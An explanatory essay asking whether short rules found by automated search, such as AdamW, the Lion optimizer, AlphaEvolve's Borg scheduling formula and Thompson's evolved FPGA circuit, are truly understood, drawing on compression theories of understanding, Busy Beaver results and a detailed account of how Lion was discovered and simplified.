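# Short machine-discovered rules that work without an explanation

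## What is the "few lines of code" reply, and what does it compare?

Training an artificial neural network requires several rules. One measures the network's errors, another adjusts the network in response, and a few more determine how its layers transform numbers. For decades people wrote these rules by hand. Automated search now finds some of them, and these "discovered rules" often fit in a few lines of code.

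*Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* (杨) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" work when it does most of it while people give high-level instructions and supervise. Anthropic is also developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, according to the independent analysis behind Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

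Figures like these raise the worry that if AI systems design their successors, people may come to depend on designs that nobody understands. The "few lines of code" reply is that discovered rules are the wrong thing to worry about. A discovered rule fits on a page, and an engineer can go through every line before using it, whereas nobody can read the mass of numbers that makes up a trained network.

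### The parts of a training run

A neural network is a function with many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through an activation function. This is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication.

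Training sets the network's weights using a loss function, a formula that scores the network's errors. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. For each weight, the computer calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The list of these numbers is the gradient. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into changes to the weights. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, and training repeats this step many thousands of times.

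A program search looks for better rules by generating many candidate programs, scoring each by experiment and keeping the best as parents of the next. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind search system of the same name, in which a language model generates the candidates. The system draws a parent program from a database, gives it to the language model together with earlier attempts, applies the edits that the model proposes, runs the result and stores it with its score. Users can include simplicity in the score. No step requires a correct explanation of why a candidate does well.

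### AdamW in eleven lines

AdamW, a human-designed optimizer, has long been the standard choice for large networks and is still used alongside newer rivals. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) searched for a better optimizer, but it applies its discovery only to the matrices inside the network's layers and still uses AdamW for the remaining weights.

In 2023 Chen, Liang and colleagues, in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, wrote AdamW as a short program. With most of its variables renamed, it looks like this:

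```
def train(weight, gradient, m, v, lr):
    squared = square(gradient)
    m = interp(gradient, m, 0.9)
    v = interp(squared, v, 0.999)
    scale = sqrt(v)
    update = m / scale
    decay = weight * 0.01
    update = update + decay
    step = lr * 0.001
    update = update * step
    return update, m, v
```

The first line lists the inputs: the weights, their gradient, two running averages *m* and *v* that start at zero, and a learning rate *lr* set at each step by a schedule. The remaining lines act on each weight separately. Line 2 squares the gradient. Lines 3 and 4 use the function *interp(x, y, a)*, which is the weighted average (1 − *a*)·*x* + *a*·*y*. Line 3 makes *m* a mixture of 10% new gradient and 90% old average. Line 4 does the same for the squared gradients with 0.1% and 99.9%, so *v* includes more of the older gradients than *m* does. Line 5 takes the square root of *v*,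 which gives the typical size of the weight's gradient, and line 6 divides the average gradient by that size.

Lines 7 and 8 add a hundredth of the weight to the update. Since training subtracts the update, this pulls every weight a little towards zero, which is called weight decay. Lines 9 and 10 shrink the result to the step size the schedule sets. The last line returns the update and the two averages, which the next step needs. A loop around the program subtracts the update from the weights, computes a fresh gradient on new data and calls the program again. For simplicity, Chen and colleagues left out the full AdamW's correction for the averages starting at zero and the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

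A reader can work out much of what these lines do by hand. If the gradient of one weight stays at 0.2 for a long time, *m* settles at 0.2 and *v* at 0.04. The square root of *v* is then 0.2, so line 6 gives 1. A gradient that stays at 0.002 also gives 1, because the size of a steady gradient doesn't affect the result. The result does depend on how consistent the gradient is. If it flips between 0.2 and −0.2 at every step, *m* shrinks to about 0.01, and line 6 gives about a twentieth as much.

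Nobody can do this with the weights. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish their models' weight counts, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion weights. Reading them at one per second would take about 30,000 years, and almost none of the numbers would mean anything on its own.

### Who makes the reply

Chen and colleagues used a program search to find Lion, an optimizer even shorter than AdamW, and gave three reasons for searching among programs. An algorithm has to be written as a program anyway before a computer can run it. Programs are easier than neural networks to analyze, understand and transfer to new tasks. And a program's length roughly measures its complexity, which helps a search select simple programs, often the ones that generalize. They were comparing programs with neural networks that output the weight changes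 directly. Earlier researchers had trained such networks, typically on a few small tasks, and those learned optimizers struggled with much larger models and longer training.

Google DeepMind makes the same case with a rule that has run in its data centers since at least 2024. The rule is not part of a neural network, but it is the clearest example that any proponent offers. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A bad assignment strands resources: a machine runs out of memory, say, while half its processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve found a formula that ranks the machines for each incoming job. If *p* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *q* the share of its free memory, the formula is

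score = −(*p* + *q* + *q*/*p* + *p*/*q*)

and Borg, among other objectives, picks the machine with the highest score. (The program's own names for the two shares contain the word "residual", which suggests the part left over rather than the part used.) Take a job that needs 2 processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory:

| Free on the machine | *p* | *q* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 16 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
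| 2.5 cores, 5 GB | 0.8 | 0.8 | −3.6 |
| 4 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |

The two ratios add up to 2 when *p* equals *q* and to more when they differ, so the formula ranks a machine higher if its free processors and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. This keeps either from running out early. The terms *p* and *q* by themselves favor machines with plenty of room. An engineer can work this out in a few minutes.

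Novikov and colleagues report that the formula recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources of Google's fleet. They preferred it to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network would have learned scheduling by trial and error, because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement, lists the same four advantages of human-readable code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure and listed the building blocks of neural networks among its uses.

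Some proponents admit that not all code is readable. AlphaEvolve can evolve programs of several hundred lines. Li and colleagues observe that unrestricted code search often yields optimizers that are invalid, redundant or hard to interpret. They address this with a small special-purpose language with typed building blocks, such as momentum, scaling and weight decay. A compiler rejects ill-formed candidates before training starts, and the restriction keeps the discovered optimizers, in their words, "compact and inspectable".

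This is a good argument. When a search could produce either a neural network or a short program for the same job, the program lets an engineer inspect every operation before deployment, trace a fault to a line and remove anything that doesn't belong. If AI systems improve AI through such programs, people can audit each improvement as it arrives.

But the case rests on comparing two ways of doing the same job, either a scheduling formula with a scheduling network or a written optimizer with a learned one. Comparing eleven lines of code with a trillion weights is different, because AdamW cannot replace the weights of a language model. A laboratory that trains with AdamW ends up with both, and the optimizer's readable code does not reduce the number of weights.

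### Three questions under one word

The reply relies heavily on the word "interpretable", and two groups of its supporters apply that word to the same formula in opposite ways. In *ResearchEVO*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) run their own program search and contrast its "human-interpretable" results with AlphaEvolve's most famous one, a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. That is one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. Zhao and colleagues describe the procedure as a set of coefficients "whose optimality no human can explain". They also class AlphaEvolve's data-center scheduling as a black-box improvement, although Google DeepMind presents the formula behind it, given above, as its showpiece of readable code.

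The formula is not a black box in the way a trained network is, but Novikov and colleagues support it with measurements rather than a derivation. The matrix procedure is a clearer example of the same gap. Anyone can multiply out the 48 products and confirm that they give the right answer for every pair of matrices, but that check does not show why 48 are enough. It also does not show whether 47 would do, since Novikov and colleagues present 48 as an upper bound, not an optimum.

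The rule that Zhao and colleagues offer as their interpretable alternative also doesn't show why it works. It is part of a decoder, a program that infers from detector signals which errors have struck a quantum computer. The rule multiplies the decoder's weight for a possible error by 1.5 if the error lies at the boundary of the code, by 1.2 if it touches the quantity that the code protects, by 1.3 if it sets off a single isolated detector, and by 1.0 if it lies in the interior. Multiplying by 1.0 changes nothing, so only three of the four factors have an effect. The rule lowered the average error rate from 0.257 to 0.254. It is easy to follow, but reading it doesn't reveal why the boundary factor should be 1.5 and not 1.3. The reasons that Zhao and colleagues give come from a separate writing stage, which searches the literature after the rule is final. They call the design principle of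 that stage "post-hoc rationalization".

The word covers at least three questions: what the rule computes, what it will do in a setting where nobody has tried it, and why it works.

Reading a short rule's code shows completely what the rule computes, and the reply is strongest on this point. The eleven lines determine AdamW's update for any weight, gradient and history. Hardware engineers can go further because they have a specification to check a design against. In the 2026 account from Google DeepMind, its chief scientist Jeff Dean recalls a circuit from AlphaEvolve that was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into Google's next chips. A surprising circuit is acceptable as long as its outputs are provably right. An optimizer has no such specification. Its update is right if training produces a good network, and reading the code can't show that because the code contains neither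 the network nor the data.

That is also why reading the code gives only partial answers about new settings. An optimizer's output affects its later input. Each update changes the weights, the changed weights produce the next gradient, and that gradient enters *m* and *v*. Li and colleagues, who want optimizers to be inspectable, call an optimizer a "coupled dynamical system" and warn that small design changes can substantially alter its stability, so they choose their final optimizer through long training runs, not by inspection or short tests alone. Google's engineers did not rely on inspection either. They tried the scheduling formula in a simulator with past workloads, then on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and measured again after the rollout. Borg also limits the damage a bad formula can do, because it ranks only machines that it has already found able to run the job.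 A poor score can waste capacity but cannot send a job to a machine without room for it. The training loop that Chen and colleagues print has no such safeguard and applies AdamW's output directly to the weights.

An explanation of why a rule works also covers when it will fail and what changing it will do. The arithmetic above shows that AdamW takes equal steps for steady gradients of any size, but not why equal steps should produce a good language model. It is similarly unclear why the scheduling formula works. It prefers roomy machines, whereas best fit, a classic packing rule, puts each item into the fullest bin that can still hold it. The recovered 0.7% might come from the terms that reward balance, the terms that reward room, or the combination of the two on Google's particular workloads. An ablation, which removes one part of a rule and measures what changes, could separate these possibilities,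 but the ablations that Novikov and colleagues report remove parts of AlphaEvolve's search, not parts of the formula it found.

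## Is a short description already an understanding?

Mathematicians and philosophers have defended versions of the idea that finding a short description of something means understanding it. Someone who likes short rules could therefore argue that the missing explanation matters less as the rules get shorter, since a one-line formula leaves little else to know. But the most careful version of the idea supports the "few lines of code" reply less than it seems to.

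### Comprehension as compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin sums the idea up as "comprehension is compression". His paper *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002) treats a scientific theory as a computer program that calculates observations, and defines the complexity of a thing as the size of the simplest theory for it. A program that stores a century of planetary positions and prints them on request explains nothing, whereas a few equations explain a great deal because they generate the same positions from a much shorter description.

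Kolmogorov complexity is the standard measure of how short a description can be. Wikipedia's *Kolmogorov complexity* defines it as the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs a given object. One line of code can output a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Switching to another programming language changes the length by at most a constant, which is the length of a translator between the two languages.

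No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Writing a short program that prints an object puts an upper limit on the object's complexity. But to show that no shorter program works, we would have to know which of the shorter programs eventually print the object and which run forever.

Coin tosses also show a weakness in Chaitin's idea. Their complexity is nearly the highest possible for a sequence of their length, yet there is little to understand about them beyond the fact that someone tossed a fair coin. The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that Chaitin accepts too few kinds of description, since Kolmogorov was trying to describe randomness.

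In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes a version of this idea that avoids the problem. He starts from students who cram for a logic exam. A student may have memorized a derivation of twenty or thirty steps that the teacher could not recite, but the teacher can rebuild it from some basic facts and general methods. Wilkenfeld holds that understanding consists in this ability. On his account, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. The exact order of past coin tosses is rarely useful, so being unable to compress it does not show a lack of understanding.

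A person must also be able to unpack the representation. Logicians can write all the connectives of elementary logic with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where *p*|*q* means that *p* and *q* are not both true. "Not *p*" becomes *p*|*p*, and "*p* and *q*" becomes (*p*|*q*)|(*p*|*q*). Using one symbol keeps the vocabulary small, but most people then have to memorize the proofs by rote. Wilkenfeld knew a graduate student who memorized an entire proof about such a system and would have been lost after forgetting a single step.

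On this account, whether a discovered rule amounts to understanding depends on what the rule compresses. The eleven-line AdamW program compresses an enormous table that lists the update for every combination of weight, gradient and running averages. Someone who knows the program can regenerate any entry, and so understands what AdamW computes. But the table leaves out the facts that led engineers to adopt AdamW, such as which networks it trains well and at what learning rates. Someone has to run the training to get those facts from the program. Wilkenfeld considers this kind of case and concludes that a person who only knows which button launches a prediction program does not understand much.

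Even if understanding is compression, a rule's short length doesn't show that anyone understands why it works. If it did, engineers would understand Lion better than AdamW simply because Lion is shorter. A compressed account of why AdamW works would be a short theory of training that let a person work out results without doing the training runs. That theory would be separate from the rule and perhaps far longer.

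Shortness is some evidence that a successful rule will generalize. A curve with enough free coefficients can pass close to every point in a data set, including the measurement errors, and then miss the next point. In Wilkenfeld's example of 22 points, a quadratic curve with an error term is better to remember than a tenth-degree polynomial, though Wilkenfeld concedes that the polynomial would be the better understanding of those 22 points alone. Similarly, a short rule has little room to store the quirks of the tasks used to select it, so its success on them is stronger evidence that it will work on others. Chen and colleagues preferred short programs partly for this reason. But the argument applies equally to every rule of the same length, so it doesn't explain why a particular rule works.

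### Knowing what would happen otherwise

Other philosophers hold that to understand something is to grasp why it happens, and that people show this by answering "what if" questions. James Woodward says a causal explanation must show how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. Wilkenfeld describes several related accounts. For Stephen Grimm, to grasp an explanation is to see how changes in one variable show up as changes in another. Henk de Regt requires the ability to recognize a theory's characteristic consequences, often without exact calculation. Michael Strevens removes from a causal explanation every detail that made no difference to the outcome. In one of his examples, Rasputin's killers gave him poisoned cakes and threw him into a river. He drowned, so the explanation of his death leaves out the poison.

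By these standards, reading a rule's text is only the start of understanding it. AdamW's text includes the number 0.999, but whether training would suffer with 0.99 depends on how training runs behave. Researchers can apply Strevens's criterion experimentally by running an ablation.

The "what if" view has trouble with subjects in which nothing could have been otherwise. People understand mathematical truths even though these have no causes, and Wilkenfeld takes this as a reason to prefer compression as the more general account. *Understanding as representation manipulability* (Wilkenfeld, 2013) was closer to the "what if" view and tied understanding to the ability to manipulate a mental representation of the thing understood. Wilkenfeld's later compression account drops that requirement, because a logician could have a compressed grasp of a proof without being able to adapt it to other logics.

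Optimizers, unlike proofs, are part of a causal process, and their users keep changing the network, the data and the hardware. For those users, the effect of a change is the useful information that Wilkenfeld's definition requires. The two views therefore require nearly the same abilities when applied to optimizers.

### A test in five steps

Both views judge understanding by what a person can do, so it can be tested. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim tested it by having chess grandmasters learn concepts from the chess system AlphaZero by solving puzzles, without verbal explanations. Their puzzle performance improved, and their comments suggested some explicit grasp of the ideas, though it was hard to evaluate how complete that grasp was.

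A rule of a few lines can be examined at a finer scale. The simplest optimizer, for example, subtracts a tenth of the gradient *g* from the weight *w*. When it trains a single weight on the bowl-shaped loss ½*aw*², the gradient is *aw*. The number *a* is the curvature, which is larger for a steeper bowl.

| Step | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy | Write the rule down correctly | New weight = *w* − 0.1*g* |
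| 2. Run | Work out the output by hand | If *a* = 5 and *w* = 8, then *g* = 40 and the new weight is 4 |
| 3. Predict failures | Say in advance where the rule will stop working | If *a* is above 20, every step overshoots and the weight grows |
| 4. Predict changes | Say in advance what an alteration will do | With 0.05 instead of 0.1, the limit rises to 40, but at *a* = 5 each step shrinks the weight by a quarter instead of a half |
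| 5. Derive | Obtain the rule from stated assumptions | If *a* is at most 10, then 0.1 gives the best guaranteed progress |

The answers for steps 3 and 4 come from one line of algebra. If *c* is the fraction of the gradient that the optimizer subtracts, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − *ca*. The weight shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so *ca* must be between 0 and 2. With *c* = 0.1, the limit is *a* = 20.

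The derivation in step 5 assumes only that the curvature *a* is at most 10. A step then lowers the loss by *cg*² − ½*ac*²*g*², which is at least *cg*² − 5*c*²*g*². This guaranteed progress is largest at *c* = 0.1. Someone who had never seen the rule could have derived its only number this way.

Step 2 is close to what the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls simulatability, which means that a person can work through a model's whole calculation in reasonable time. A person can do this for one AdamW update to one weight, but not for a trillion-weight network. Explaining why a rule works requires steps 3 and 4, and the predictions have to come before the experiment because people can make almost any result look expected afterwards.

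Step 5 assumes that the loss is shaped like a single bowl. The loss of a real network is not, so a flawless derivation can still give wrong predictions about training. Conversely, an engineer who has watched many runs collapse may predict the next collapse without deriving anything.

How far up the scale a rule needs to get depends on its purpose. The physicist Mario Krenn, whom Newsroom America also cites, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. He finds this unacceptable because physics aims to understand everything from first principles, which requires step 5. A company that wants to avoid wasting a training run could be content with step 3.

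### Short programs with long proofs

Predicting what a program will do can be arbitrarily hard, even when you can run it. The clearest examples are Turing machines, a simple model of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a handful of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. If the entry is blank, the machine halts.

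In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver game, which looks for the machines that do the most before they halt. S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a machine with *n* states can take, starting from a tape of zeros, and still halt. This machine is a winner for two states:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
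| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

The head starts on the third of the four cells shown below, in state A:

| Step | State and symbol | Tape after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | B reads 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | A reads 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | B reads 0 | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A reads 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | B reads 1 | 1 1 1 1 (halt) |

So S(2) is 6. The maximum is 21 steps for three states and 107 for four. For five states it is 47,176,870, which *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved with Coq, a program that checks proofs. The table for the machine that runs this long has only ten entries. For six states, the maximum is known to exceed a tower of powers 2^2^2^… whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

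A program's length and its running time are therefore very different quantities. The physicist Charles Bennett used running time to define another measure of complexity, logical depth. An object has depth *d* at significance *s* if every program that outputs it in fewer than *d* steps could itself be compressed by at least *s* bits. Any faster program thus includes at least *s* bits that a slower one could have computed. The alternating digits are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. The coin tosses are shallow too, because a program that contains them runs quickly and cannot be compressed. Deep objects lie between these extremes and can be produced from a short description, but only slowly. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a blog post on Bennett's measure, gives a "slow growth law" for depth, under which a fast deterministic process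 cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one.

A long run doesn't show that a program is hard to understand, because for some programs a few lines are enough to prove that they halt. But no computable function of a program's length bounds the length of the shortest such proof for every program that halts.

The argument needs a formal proof system with three properties. A computer can check whether a text is a valid proof, the system proves only true statements about halting, and it accepts the full record of a finished run as a proof that the program halts. Every halting program then has at least one proof, and therefore a shortest one. The argument goes as follows:

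1. Suppose there were a computable function *f* such that every halting program of length *n* has a proof of halting with at most *f*(*n*) symbols.
2. Take any program, measure its length *n* and compute *f*(*n*).
3. List every text of at most *f*(*n*) symbols. The list is finite, though usually enormous.
4. Check each text to see whether it is a valid proof that the program halts.
5. If one of them is, the program halts, because the system proves only truths. If none is, the program runs forever, because a halting program would have had a proof on the list.
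6. This procedure would decide for every program whether it halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so *f* does not exist.

Turing's result has a short proof as well. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program halts. Someone could then write a program C that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program halts when given its own text. C loops forever if the program halts and stops if it doesn't. Given its own text, C would halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is a contradiction, so no such procedure can exist.

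For any computable limit on proof length, such as the square of the program's length or a tower of powers, some halting program has no proof of halting that short. Such programs exist at infinitely many lengths, since a lookup table could handle a finite number of exceptions. Blanchard and colleagues make the corresponding argument for running time, that anyone who could compute S(*n*) could decide halting by running a program for that many steps. The version with proofs is stronger because it also covers arguments that show a program halts without running it.

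Programs that never halt can be even harder to understand, because they have no finished run to record. Every attempt to classify the five-state machine Skelet #17 failed until *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proved that it never halts. The Coq version of the proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

Antihydra is a six-state machine that runs forever exactly if a claim about one sequence of numbers is true. The sequence starts at 8, and each even number *x* is followed by 3*x*/2 and each odd one by (3*x* − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. The claim is that at no point are there more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the chance that Antihydra ever halts at a decimal point followed by more than 224 million zeros, but nobody had a proof when they wrote. The wiki of bbchallenge, the online collaboration behind their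 result, listed 608 undecided six-state machines on October 30, 2026, counting equivalent machines as one.

The usual axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove that some longer programs run forever. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the set theory ZF and halts if it finds one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove that this machine runs forever unless ZF is contradictory. According to a wiki passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, someone used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 to find a 192-state machine that searches for a contradiction in another set theory, New Foundations.

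These results describe the worst case over all programs. They refute the general inference that a short program must be easy to explain, but they prove nothing about any particular optimizer. Even among small Turing machines, the hard cases are rare. Blanchard and colleagues had to settle 181,385,789 five-state machines, and general methods handled all but 13. AdamW's eleven lines contain no loop, so they obviously finish. It is harder to say what happens when training applies them many thousands of times to a changing network, though that question might have a short answer. The theorem only means that nobody can infer a short answer from the number of lines.

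### What the text of a rule leaves out

Even unlimited proofs would not be enough if the rule's text lacks the facts that decide the outcome. The optimizer in the five-step test works on a bowl of curvature 5, but at curvature 30 the same line of code turns a weight of 8 into −16 and then into 32. The curvature depends on the network and the data, and the rule's description length includes neither.

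Thompson (1997), *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes an extreme example from 1996. An evolutionary search designed a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells and connections depend on bits in its memory. The search used a 10 × 10 corner of a chip with 64 × 64 cells, and 1,800 bits specified a complete circuit. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by giving a steady high output for one and a steady low output for the other. Many people thought this couldn't be done with such a circuit, which had no clock and whose cells each passed on a signal in a few nanoseconds, while the tones had periods of 1 millisecond and 0.1 milliseconds.

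The search started with 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each into the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. Circuits with higher scores tended to have more offspring in the next generation. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. By about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 for analysis. The run took two to three weeks.

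Thompson had all 1,800 bits of the design and could draw every connection. Only about half the cells and wires had any path to the output. He then froze as many cells as he could at constant values without changing the circuit's behavior, which left 32 cells. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet freezing one of them severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected an interaction through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling between neighboring cells.

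The circuit also depended on the temperature and its position on the chip. It worked across the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved, but at 23.5°C and 43°C its output for one of the tones became unsteady. On a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

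Engineers who later analyzed the circuit explained much of it. Treated as ordinary logic, most of the circuit settles into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. The input then stays high for 50 or 500 microseconds, depending on the tone, and the engineers detected no activity in the circuit during that time. Yet the output is correct within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, so the circuit somehow measures the length of the pulse.

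The engineers worked out what happens after the pulse. The pulse's length slightly changes the starting state of one part of the circuit, which changes how that part oscillates over the next 100 nanoseconds, and the other parts turn the difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie along the paths of these signals and affect their delays. But the engineers never found what stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out circulating glitches and self-heating, among other causes, and their best guess was a stray capacitance that slowly charges or discharges. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips behaved like the original. They also traced the circuit's ancestry back to the first version that responded to frequency. That version's logic diagram was identical to that of its immediate predecessor, which did not respond.

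On the five-step test, this circuit is easy to copy, but running its logic by hand gives the wrong answer because the output depends on more than the logic. The engineers could still partly predict its failures without knowing how the timing works. The logic returns to the same fixed state in every cycle of the input, so the circuit is highly unlikely to change its behavior suddenly after months of normal operation.

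Ordinary software avoids most of these problems because chip designers follow rules that make the output depend only on the logic. Thompson deliberately left the search free to ignore those rules. An optimizer's update is the same on any two working computers, apart from rounding. Its text mainly leaves out the network and the data, which engineers can at least record and vary. Thompson proposed to do the same with hardware by testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the search would favor circuits that work in all these conditions.

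## How was the Lion optimizer found, and has anyone explained why it works?

The Lion optimizer was found by an evolutionary search, as Thompson's circuit was. Lion's discoverers suggested a reason why it works when they published it in February 2023, and theorists have since proposed others. Lion therefore shows how much people can explain about a short rule after finding that it works.

### How the search worked

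Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google, who wrote AdamW as the eleven-line program above, searched among programs of the same form. Each candidate is a list of assignments, each applying one of about 45 mathematical functions to constants or existing variables. The team also tried adding conditions and loops but saw no improvement.

The search began with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each cycle it drew two programs at random, copied the better one and changed the copy by inserting a random statement, deleting a statement or altering one of a statement's inputs. The new program then replaced the oldest one in the population. Starting from AdamW gave the search a large advantage. When the team tested two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, the best of them was still much worse than AdamW.

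The search scored each candidate by using it to train a very small network, which took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU v2 chips. In one of these proxy tasks, the network was a three-layer image classifier trained on a tenth of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, with the images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. In another, it was a two-layer language model trained on sequences of 32 tokens with a vocabulary of 3,000.

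Each search used 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but only 20,000 to 30,000 of them needed a training run. Most of the others computed the same thing as an earlier program in a different way, so the software reused the earlier score. The team ran five searches, then started another round from the best program so far. In total, this took about 3,000 TPU v2 days.

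A high score on a proxy task was weak evidence of a good optimizer. The team also tested programs on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. In many runs, the proxy score kept rising while the score on the larger task began to fall, because the search was fitting details specific to the small task, which the team calls meta-overfitting. This began about 15% of the way through one run and about 90% through another. Across 50 runs, those in which it began later tended to produce optimizers that transferred better.

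The team therefore chose the winner by testing programs on progressively larger tasks. A program had to beat the baseline on a task ten times larger than the proxy before it was tested on one a hundred times larger. Even the larger test was much smaller than real training jobs, which could be more than 10,000 times larger than the proxy.

### From 21 assignments to six

The raw program behind Lion has 21 assignments, and many of them do nothing. One subtracts a variable from itself, and another changes the learning rate after the program has used it for the last time. Removing such statements automatically, with some regrouping, leaves 12 assignments. With variables renamed to match the AdamW program, the result is:

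```
def train(weight, gradient, m, v, lr):
    gradient = clip(gradient, lr)
    gradient = arcsin(gradient)
    m = interp(gradient, v, 0.899)
    squared = m * m
    v = interp(gradient, m, 1.109)
    size = sqrt(squared)
    update = m / size
    decay = weight * 0.4602
    update = update + decay
    step = lr * 0.0002
    m = cosh(update)
    update = update * step
    return update, m, v
```

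People then simplified it by hand. The published Lion has six assignments:

```
def train(weight, gradient, v, lr):
    update = interp(gradient, v, 0.9)
    update = sign(update)
    v = interp(gradient, v, 0.99)
    decay = weight * λ
    update = update + decay
    update = update * lr
    return update, v
```

Lion blends the new gradient with a running average of old ones, then applies the function *sign* to each number in the blend, which returns 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. This keeps only the direction of each change, so every weight moves by the same amount, apart from weight decay, whose strength, λ, the user chooses.

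Some of the manual changes preserve the program's output exactly and others do not:

| Change | Grounds | Same output? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop *cosh* | The next call overwrites *m* before reading it | Yes |
| Replace the square, root and division with *sign* | A number divided by its own size is 1 or −1 | Yes, unless *m* is exactly zero |
| Stop storing *m* | The new *v* depends only on the gradient and the old *v* | Yes |
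| Drop *clip* and *arcsin* | Quality did not fall without them | No |
| Round the averaging constants | None given | No |

The *arcsin* line hardly mattered, because the arcsine of a small number is almost equal to the number (for 0.1 it is about 0.1002). The *clip* line has more effect. It shrinks the whole gradient whenever its overall length exceeds the schedule's current value, so an unusually large gradient counts for less in the running average. Xiangning Chen and colleagues removed it because an experiment showed no loss of quality without it, but they gave no argument that it could never matter.

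The rounding changed the rule more than it seems to. Substituting the line for *m* into the line for *v* shows what the two constants do together:

new *v* = −0.109 × gradient + 1.109 × (0.101 × gradient + 0.899 × old *v*) ≈ 0.003 × gradient + 0.997 × old *v*

A running average that keeps a fraction *a* of its old value has a memory of about 1/(1 − *a*) steps, after which a gradient's influence has fallen to roughly a third. For 0.997, that is about 330 steps. However, the printed program truncates one constant from 0.89999998 to 0.899, and with the raw value the memory is about 560 steps. The team rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is 0.99, which gives a memory of 100 steps. A gradient's influence therefore fades about five times faster in the published Lion than in the program that won the search. These memory lengths are calculated from the printed programs, and the team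 does not report them.

### What Lion achieved

The clearest improvements were in training vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to patches of an image. Some of the comparisons used Adafactor, a human-designed optimizer that needs less memory than AdamW:

| Training task | Other optimizer | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy | 75.48% (AdamW) | 77.44% |
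| The same, with strong random distortion of the training images | 80.12% (AdamW) | 80.77% |
| ResNet-50, an older type of image network | 76.34% (AdamW) | 76.45% |
| BASIC-L, an image-and-text model, ImageNet accuracy without training on its labels | 85.7% (Adafactor) | 88.3% |
| Language model with 7.5 billion weights, average over 21 language-understanding tasks | 61.3 (Adafactor) | 61.7 |

Lion also reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps on one image-generation task. It stores one running average instead of two, so training ViT-B/16 took 8 TPU v4 chips, compared with at least 16 for AdamW. Google put Lion into production, including in the model that predicts clicks on search ads.

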